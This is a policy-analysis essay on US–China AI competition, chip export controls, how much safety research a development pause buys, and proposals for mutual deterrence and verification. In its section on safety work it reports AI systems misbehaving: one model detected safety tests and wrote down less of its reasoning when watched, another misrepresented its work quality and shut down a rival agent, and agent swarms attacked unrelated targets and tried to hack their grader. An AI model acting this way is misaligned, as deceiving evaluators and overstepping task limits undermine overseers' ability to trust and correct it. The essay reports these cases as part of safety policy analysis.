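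China's government funds its AI developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The fund is smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined monthly revenue, based on figures reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Spending on chip factories is additional. Some of this investment would have happened without the controls, because in 2017, five years before they began, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

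The controls probably did strengthen China's resolve, though, and the best evidence is how China has treated Nvidia's H200 chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). If Beijing had only wanted as much computing power as possible this year, it would have let the chips in. It seems willing to go slower now to depend less on a supplier that has already cut it off more than once.

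China's trade records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia's records show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart reports that Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it does not prove smuggling. A separate study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If so, some of the models that people cite as proof of Chinese self-reliance are instead evidence of leaky controls.

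**Efficiency.** A chip shortage gives engineers a reason to get more out of each chip. Chinese developers often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a large model is active at any moment. They may also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of better American ones. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese companies deny relying on it. To the extent that Chinese developers do rely on distillation, their progress partly depends on American progress, and a halt in the United States would slow China too.

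Export controls have angered China but have not ended its cooperation with the United States. After the March 2025 blacklisting, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Beijing also promised unspecified countermeasures against the November 2026 rule. In October, however, the two governments were making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

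### How many months behind?

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models directly, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Other researchers compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this second comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, based its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

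| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, late 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | 64 days on release, 93 days a month later |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
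| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |

On Raschka's measure, a model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it, so the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore fell further behind between his two dates without getting any worse. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap is larger on private benchmarks, which suggests that public ones overstate how well open-weight models perform. A gap of somewhat more than half a year therefore seems more likely than one of two or three months.

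It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. User ratings of chatbots suggest that it has nearly closed. According to Fortune (2026), the top American model scored more than 1,300 in May 2023 and its Chinese rival less than 1,000, but the difference had almost disappeared by March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on one benchmark fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in the autumn. Yet on another index, China's best model scored 47 in November against 65 for the American leader, a gap of 28%. Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy, so a percentage gap is a poor guide to how long the trailing side needs to catch up. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

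### Compared with what?

Supporters of the controls can point out that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Critics can reply that China has stayed within months of the frontier despite the chip shortage, and is building a chip industry that will make it less vulnerable to the next embargo. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, thinks China's skill at getting the most out of the hardware it has could weaken the American restrictions.

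Both sides can accept all the figures above, because they disagree about what China would have done without the controls, which none of the figures estimate. Simply comparing the periods before and after the controls won't provide an estimate either, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the controls began, and there was hardly any chatbot race to measure before then.

Amazon faces no export controls and can buy any American chip, but its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Something besides chips, such as talent or priorities, can evidently put a company several months behind. This is only one model, though, and Amazon may not have been trying to reach the frontier with it.

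A better estimate would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how much of their efficiency they owe to the shortage. A rough calculation shows why both figures matter. At the central growth rates given earlier, effective compute grows about ninefold a year, so a developer with a third of the chips it wanted falls about six months behind. The shortages in the table are hypothetical.

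| Chinese computing power, as a share of what it would have been | Delay if the shortage prompts no new efficiency | Delay if it makes methods 1.5 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 months | 2 months |
| A third | 6 months | 4 months |
| A fifth | 9 months | 7 months |

The controls would speed China up only if the extra efficiency they caused outweighed the lost chips. In the middle row, the shortage alone would have to make methods more than three times as efficient. That is a lot to expect, since American companies are also trying hard to save computing power.

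The controls have most likely slowed Chinese frontier training by some months so far and made China more determined to do without American chips later. The slowdown comes first because a shortage holds a company back as soon as it runs out of chips, while a new chip industry takes years to build.

Efficiency gains in China complicate this for safety researchers because the gains spread beyond China. Chinese companies publish the weights and designs of many of their models, so an American company with far more chips can use the same ideas. China's position in the race might hardly change, but both countries would get closer to superintelligence.

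### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. According to ChinaTalk, the licence requirement would cover the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries prepare the final version.

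In some ways the draft looks like a response in kind. Its first threshold matches one in a 2023 American executive order. China has also used the list this way before. It added algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft as a response to Western countries' demands for control over key technologies.

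But the American controls withhold something that China needs and cannot yet make well. China's draft controls would do little to slow American developers, who don't need Chinese models to train their own. The draft would mostly keep Chinese know-how at home, partly by making it harder for foreigners to take over Chinese startups. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, and it promises automatic licences for much open-source work. The draft is probably meant mainly to protect a valuable industry, and secondarily to give China some bargaining power. Restricting rare earths, which foreign manufacturers do need, would be much closer to retaliation in kind.

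ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives companies a reason to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final, because it doesn't cover technology that is already public. Anyone who announces in advance the date a red line takes effect risks a similar rush.

### What carries over to threats against training runs

An attack that destroyed most of China's AI chips would create a much worse shortage than the controls have. Experience so far suggests that this would gain some time before any surge of investment caught up, but not that it would end the project. Chinese companies have made up for missing chips by renting, smuggling and economising, and a state at risk of sabotage could prepare beforehand to do the same.

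The controls also show how slowly a government can react. Washington took three years to close the rental gap, although the chips were in known data centres in friendly countries. Better chip tracking and a steadier policy would both have helped. An administration that halts sales in April and resumes them in July gives its rival reason to doubt that it would keep up a sabotage campaign, which is far more dangerous than a trade restriction.

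The export controls provide almost no evidence about deterrence itself. China has kept trying to build more capable models, but no one offered to ease the controls if it stopped. The controls also slow only one side, so they buy time for safety work only if the leader uses its lead for that work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, and therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

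## How much safety work does a delay buy?

A delay gives safety researchers more time, but what they achieve in it can vary widely. A year's delay could produce very little safety work if governments bar researchers from the laboratories, or more than an ordinary year would if companies move good engineers from building models to making them safe.

### What the work needs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

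That argument applies to only some kinds of safety work.

| Work | What it needs | Effect of a halt in new models |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model files and fixing software flaws | Engineers and time | Helps in full |
| Writing laws and building verification systems | Officials, time and some cooperation between states | Helps if the states are still talking |
| Studying how current models think and misbehave | Access to good existing models | Helps if companies keep letting researchers in |
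| Checking that a method works on a stronger model | The stronger model | Postpones the answer |
| Using AI to do safety research | The best AI assistant available | Leaves researchers with today's assistants |

Security is the simplest case because developers can fix vulnerabilities and isolate training clusters without waiting for a stronger model. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

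Other problems appear only once a model is capable enough. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's model Astra could recognise a safety test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers with only a weaker model to study might not have run into either problem.

Safety work also needs money. METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than a thousand times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap between funding for safety work and funding for AI development, since METR is one organisation and Anthropic also pays for safety research.

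Then someone has to test the results. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that a safety claim is only as reliable as the test behind it. Scores can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. Testing can also be dangerous. After some incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access.

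Finally, developers have to act on what the tests show. According to 80,000 Hours, the people testing Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A longer delay would have given the testers more time but wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to act on their findings.

### The safety-learning function

In Tan's model of the race, the chance that AI is safe grows with the time spent on research:

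chance of safe AI = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here t is the number of years of safety research before deployment, and λ (lambda) is the rate of progress. The chance starts at zero and approaches 100% without reaching it.

If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance is 18% after one year and 45% after three. If a three-year halt cuts researchers off from the best models and halves λ to 0.1, the chance after three years is only 26%, the same as after eighteen months at the full rate. That is still higher than the 18% from one year at the full rate, and the halt would do worse than that only if λ fell by more than two-thirds.

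Adoption time matters most when the delay is short. If each result takes six months to test and build into a model, only results from the first half of a one-year delay can be used by its end, and the 18% falls to 10%.

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured λ. Tan chose the function to represent diminishing returns to research, and it equates waiting with learning. It also makes eventual success certain, although a method that works on one model could fail on a more capable one. With a constant λ, a field that has found nothing in ten years has the same 18% chance of success in its eleventh year as in its first, which is hard to believe.

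*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) lets λ rise as funding increases, so each year's contribution has to be added separately. If λ is 0.1 in each of the first two years and 0.4 in the third, the total is 0.6 and the chance of safe AI is 45%. Applying the third year's rate to all three years would overstate that chance as 70%.

Kapelko also points out that money meant for safety can end up making models more capable. Suppose extra funding raises λ from 0.2 to 0.25 but brings deployment forward from three years to two. The chance of safe AI falls from 45% to 39%, even though the researchers are working faster.

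### How hard the problem looks in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes some of the behaviour behind the change. In controlled tests, the model Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work, and in an experiment with several AI agents, it shut down a competitor.

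According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting. Developing better ways to assess the risk would therefore be a good use of a delay.

A low risk may grow as models improve. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. A delay would hold capabilities down for a while, but researchers would need to have other protections ready by the time it ended.

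Safety researchers may not have long to prepare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If it arrived at the end of that year, an 18-month safety project started in December 2026 would finish about six months too late. A six-month delay could give the project time to finish, but a six-week delay would fall well short.

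Researchers also choose projects according to how much time they expect to have. A team that could count on ten years might try to work out in full how a model reaches its answers, while a team with one year would probably look for a safeguard it could develop more quickly. MAIM would make such planning difficult because nobody could predict when the standoff would end.

Estimates of the time needed differ widely. Amodei hopes for a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that justified confidence could require decades of research, which fits Yudkowsky's thirty years.

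We can express this disagreement as different values of λ in the function. Suppose each period were long enough to give a 90% chance of safe AI, a figure that none of these people gave. λ would then be about 1.15 for two years, 0.16 for the fourteen years to 2040, and 0.08 for thirty years. The first year of research would raise the chance of safe AI by 68 percentage points at the highest λ and about 7 at the lowest.

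Amodei has said little to justify the optimistic end of this range. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful companies can build AI safely.

### How six weeks became three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said this would make up for some of the delay but by no means all.

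The AI Futures Project thinks nearly all of the time lost to the six-week pause will be made up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly 6% of its length, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

The model projects effective compute and estimates how much of it AI would need to reach particular milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to set the first milestone, the automation of coding, by measuring how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolating that trend. To judge a policy, the forecasters compare when the milestones arrive with and without it. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they report the median of a wide range of results.

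A simpler model helps explain why the answer is so small. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats a developer's capability as a stock of effective compute that training adds to every day. Suppose each day's addition grows ninefold a year as hardware and algorithms improve. If training stops for six weeks while those improvements continue, each later day of training adds more than a day did before the pause, so the developer makes up most of the lost time. A rough calculation on these assumptions gives the following delays.

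| Time left before dangerous capability when the pause begins | Delay caused by a six-week pause |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 42 days |
| 6 months | 15 days |
| 12 months | 5 days |
| 24 months | Less than 1 day |

The AI Futures model is more elaborate, so it may produce its figure somewhat differently. Still, the calculation suggests that two to three days is a plausible result for a pause that stops the largest training run but not research or chip purchases.

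Recurring delays provide much more time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build better ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this on the way to superintelligence, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, these delays rise to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Each wait interrupts the cycle in which one model helps build the next.

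This is mildly encouraging for MAIM, whose red line is meant to stop that cycle. Anthropic's six-week pause did nearly the reverse, holding back a large training run while AI-assisted research continued. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore a poor guide to what mutual restraint on an intelligence recursion would achieve.

Rivals are the other reason one company's pause adds little time for safety work. Suppose one developer would reach a dangerous capability in twelve months and another two weeks later. If only the first is delayed by six weeks, the world gains two weeks, because the second gets there first. The world gains the full six weeks only if both are delayed that long. The pauses in 2026 were not coordinated. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while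 Meta sped up.

However, followers depend partly on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. An American pause could therefore buy more time worldwide than it would if China continued at its old pace.

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. In its October filing for the share sale, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and it released new products on schedule. The article accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival government would want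 better proof before it slowed down in return.

The pause may still do more for safety than its length alone would, because moving engineers to safety work raises λ as well as t. At a λ of 0.2, three extra days of research add less than a fifth of a percentage point. If the transfers raised λ to 0.22 for a year, the gain would be about 1.6 points, roughly ten times as much. Anthropic could have moved those engineers without delaying anything, although it might have found that harder to justify.

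### Is it better to slow down early or late?

Slowing down can backfire if hardware and ideas accumulate in the meantime, a situation known as an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if (1) the limit ends suddenly or fails because developers evade it, and (2) progress can return to roughly where it would have been. A standoff under MAIM could meet both conditions. It could collapse within days, and because companies would have kept buying chips, effective compute could grow many times over during a two-year halt.

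A lasting restriction on chips avoids much of this problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length, so a level of ability three years away would take six years to reach. But the model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments on chips allow, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the case that worries supporters of MAIM.

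The argument for slowing down late is that safety research becomes more productive as models become more like the dangerous ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack essay, calls the periods when this research is more productive "critical windows". It warns that pausing too early wastes effort and may leave less time once the window opens.

To illustrate this with the function, suppose dangerous capability is two years away, and λ is 0.1 in the first year and 0.4 in the second, when researchers have better models to study.

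| Policy | Chance of safe AI |
|---|---|
| No halt | 39% |
| One-year halt at the start | 45% |
| One-year halt at the start, after which an overhang cuts the final year to six months | 33% |
| One-year halt at the end | 59% |

In this example, a late halt gains 20 points and an early one gains 6. If the early halt leads to an overhang, it does more harm than good, because it adds a year of unproductive research and removes half of the productive year.

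Halting late requires somebody to know when superintelligence is near. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the recent speedup implies superintelligence within a year. If she and the AI Futures Project are even roughly right, the productive period has already begun, and the objection that a pause would come too early is much weaker than it was in 2023. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

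Under MAIM, it is especially risky to wait until a delay would help safety work most, because a state with a nearly finished project has little reason to stop and its rival has little time to respond. States are more likely to comply with a threat when superintelligence still looks distant, but each month of delay tends to produce the least safety progress at that stage.

### Would governments spend the time on safety?

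When AI companies have chosen to slow down, they have spent at least some of the time on safety. OpenAI used its two-week pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and Anthropic moved staff. But these companies slowed down because they were worried about their own models. A state that stops because it fears sabotage may be worried mainly about its rival, and could put its best engineers to work on spying and guarding data centres.

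Some of that work would also help safety, since better security keeps out criminals as well as spies. Yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the standoff needs security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. In a world of mutual sabotage, the paper rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, which is lower than in an American race for dominance but higher than under an agreed halt.

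Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down to make AI safer. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and Beijing called the appeal "fearmongering". There are smaller signs of interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China and says that a White House accord encourages companies to admit independent evaluators.

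In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which says that the world may need the option to buy time for security and oversight. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools for doing so. The letter also says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Deterrence might relieve that pressure if it restrained everyone, but it would not determine how the time was used.

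*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes a plan for how to use the time. If automated AI research crossed a dangerous threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. MAIM includes no such incentives. If two rivals held back for three years but neglected safety so badly that λ fell to 0.05, the chance of safe AI would be 14%, lower than the 18% from a single year of research at the original rate.

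## What design would turn deterrence into usable time?

State A can threaten to sabotage state B's most dangerous AI projects without deciding whether to stop its own, what B gets for complying, or when the threat ends. Those decisions largely determine whether safety researchers get any usable time. A workable arrangement would probably have to meet six requirements.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
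|---|---|
| The limits bind A as well as B | If only B stops, the time available depends on how fast A advances |
| Responses start small | A false alarm or a minor breach leads straight to a strike |
| B has assurance that A won't attack or exploit it while it complies | Halting looks no better to B than being attacked |
| B shares in the benefits of advanced AI | Coming second looks so bad that B attempts a breakout |
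| Safety research continues during the delay | Governments close the laboratories and researchers learn little |
| Both states know what would relax the limits | The standoff collapses suddenly, or one state prolongs it to hold the other down |

Some of these requirements conflict. Starting with small responses takes time, which A may not have if B is moving fast. Safety research needs an exemption from the limits, but a developer could use it to make its models more capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build better ones does not apply to alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as safety, and two hostile governments would have trouble agreeing on what counts.

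The rule for relaxing the limits also affects how hard anyone works on safety. If the limits last three years, a government that wants more capable AI can wait. If they relax only when researchers show that the next step is safe, the same government has a reason to pay for that research.

### Five designs

**MAIM with added verification.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests several ways to make a standoff based on sabotage more stable. States could agree early not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could also show that their weapons would hit only data centres, and agree in advance on how to de-escalate a confrontation. With enough inspection and less AI infrastructure on both sides, the standoff would start to resemble an agreed halt.

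But even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither wanted dominance, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Threats meant to deter bids for dominance would do little to reduce that risk if both governments were willing to accept it.

MIRI's plan for an international halt has two stages. Governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They can do this without agreeing that a halt is necessary, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats. They later use the Off Switch to halt frontier AI work worldwide until researchers have justified confidence that it can resume without a catastrophe.

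*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI as low under a halt. It concedes that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. The ratings come from people who favour a halt, and these ratings apply to a halt that is already working. Much of the danger may come in the years before governments agree to one.

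Under the proposed Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), an international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites and develop advanced AI there. It could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. To stop the organisation, perhaps 30% of members acting together could switch off its chips remotely, and a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site as a last resort. Quotas would gradually spread computing power according to population and need.

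MSADS meets most of the six requirements on paper, but it would require the leading state to give up control of its main advantage. The 30% rule could also cause trouble, because any six members of a 20-member organisation could stop all frontier work. This would protect the others from abuse but also give those six bargaining power.

The route to MSADS is itself coercive. Willing countries, perhaps starting with France and Britain, would announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervening against states that build advanced AI outside the system. This might frighten the United States and China into talks, but the vagueness would leave a state that wanted to comply unsure what it had to do.

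Mazarr's **Resilient Equilibrium** would replace threats with reassurance. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect both its AI industry and the rest of society. A state that could still retaliate after a surprise attack would have less reason to panic. Mazarr expects the main danger to come from a series of smaller threats, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, and wants the two countries to coordinate on those.

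**AGI Rideout.** Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience. They want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces and to keep as many options open as possible for whatever world advanced AI brings.

| Requirement | MAIM with verification | MIRI's halt | MSADS | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes, for members | None | None |
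| Small first responses | Yes, through the escalation ladder | Depends on the treaty | Yes, starting with loss of access | No limit to enforce | No limit to enforce |
| Assurance | Weak, because sites stay open to attack | Mutual monitoring | Votes and off switches | Pledges and resilience | Resilience |
| Shared benefits | Left for a later agreement | Not central | Quotas and shared technology | Little | Little |
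| Protected safety research | No | The purpose of the halt | At the shared sites | Part of general resilience | Not the focus |
| Rule for relaxing | Low tolerance for risk, with no agreed test | Justified confidence, with no agreed test | Members' judgement | No limit to relax | No limit to relax |

Mazarr's strategy and AGI Rideout are mainly meant to prevent war. They might slow the race a little, since a government that is less afraid of coming second has less reason to hurry. But companies could still develop AI as fast as they liked, so safety researchers would have only as much time as the companies left them.

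Mazarr's case, published in February 2026, also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before. The faster pace makes it riskier to have no means of slowing down, though it doesn't refute Mazarr, because progress can speed up and still come in many steps.

His pledge could still be useful in an agreement that sets limits. A could promise not to attack any project that stays below the limit, which would give B an assurance that MAIM mostly lacks. His advice to hide and disperse AI facilities is harder to combine with limits, because inspectors can't check a site they don't know about. Reinforcing the walls of a declared site would interfere less with inspections.

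### Making a promise believable

If A is ahead, B needs to believe that A won't use its lead to crush B later. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines several ways a leading state could make such a promise credible and finds that most fail if that state secretly plans to break it.

Suppose A is aggressive and expects to gain 100 by exploiting decisive power over B. The next table shows how different signals would change A's choice once it has that power. The numbers are invented.

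| What A does beforehand | A's result if it keeps its promise | A's result if it breaks it | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Spends 10 on a gesture of goodwill | −10 | 90 | 100 |
| Makes a public promise, and would lose 10 in reputation by breaking it | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits 110 with a third party, and would forfeit it by breaking the promise | 0 | −10 | −10 |

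The gesture of goodwill doesn't change A's incentives, because A has spent the money whatever it does next. B also learns very little from it about A's intentions. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it will pay for the same gesture. The public promise helps slightly. Only the deposit makes A better off keeping its word, and only because it is larger than the prize. If decisive power turned out to be worth 1,000, A would break its promise and forfeit the 110 deposit.

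Another weakness of a money deposit is that if A gets it back after, say, five years, A can wait until then and attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests depositing AI chips instead. A would house many of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive A might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and B at the same time.

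Promises that state A makes before gaining decisive power are hard to enforce afterwards. States usually hold one another to their promises by threatening to withhold trade or cooperation, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer need either. Its voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if they benefited.

One remedy is to make the punishment automatic. Under the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any party could report serious violations to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes hypothetical equivalents for AI, such as a device that would cut the power to A's military data centres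 if A launched a first strike. Before accepting it, A would want to be very sure that nobody could trigger it with false evidence.

State A could also try to make betrayal impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. State B would also have to trust that A had no secret system without this restriction, and that the restricted systems would never help build an unrestricted one.

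Some more ordinary measures are available now. American law generally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders, and in some cases he can notify Congress afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests tightening these exceptions. This could be particularly relevant to MAIM, because secretly sabotaging a foreign data centre would probably count as covert action. An American promise not to sabotage a compliant China would be slightly more credible if the president couldn't break it without Congress knowing.

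None of these measures would reassure a government that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but one that doubted either would need much less reassurance. A limit that stops both states short of decisive power makes the problem even easier, because B can still punish a violation.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes something close to a limit on an intelligence recursion. According to the central passage, quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, a developer that finishes a substantially more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A public authority could extend the wait considerably. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that keeps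 a nuclear reactor from running away. He wants developers to use the time for more thorough safety tests and better protections.

The wait slows a fast recursion more than a slow one. The next table assumes a 90-day wait during which capabilities don't improve.

| Time to build the next model without a wait | Time with a wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 270 days | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2 times |
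| 30 days | 120 days | 4 times |

Even if AI could build its successor instantly, developers would produce only about four generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people could keep working with older models. A developer might also make larger improvements between generations, or claim that a new model was not substantially better than the last one. The authority would need its own way to judge whether it was.

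Amodei also wants developers to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, so they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Mowshowitz supports the idea but reports that companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on a bad result. Evaluators chosen by an American company would probably not satisfy Beijing, though foreign inspectors might be able to use their records as a starting point.

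The waiting period would bind only American developers unless other countries adopted it. Congress may consider it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and could try to pass AI legislation despite probable resistance from the White House. A law would be better evidence of American restraint than a company's announcement, because China could see whether Washington repealed it. Showing that companies were obeying the law would still require inspections.

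### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

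Of the late-2026 proposals, this one comes closest to a rule for relaxing limits, but it does not specify who would enforce the limits or decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

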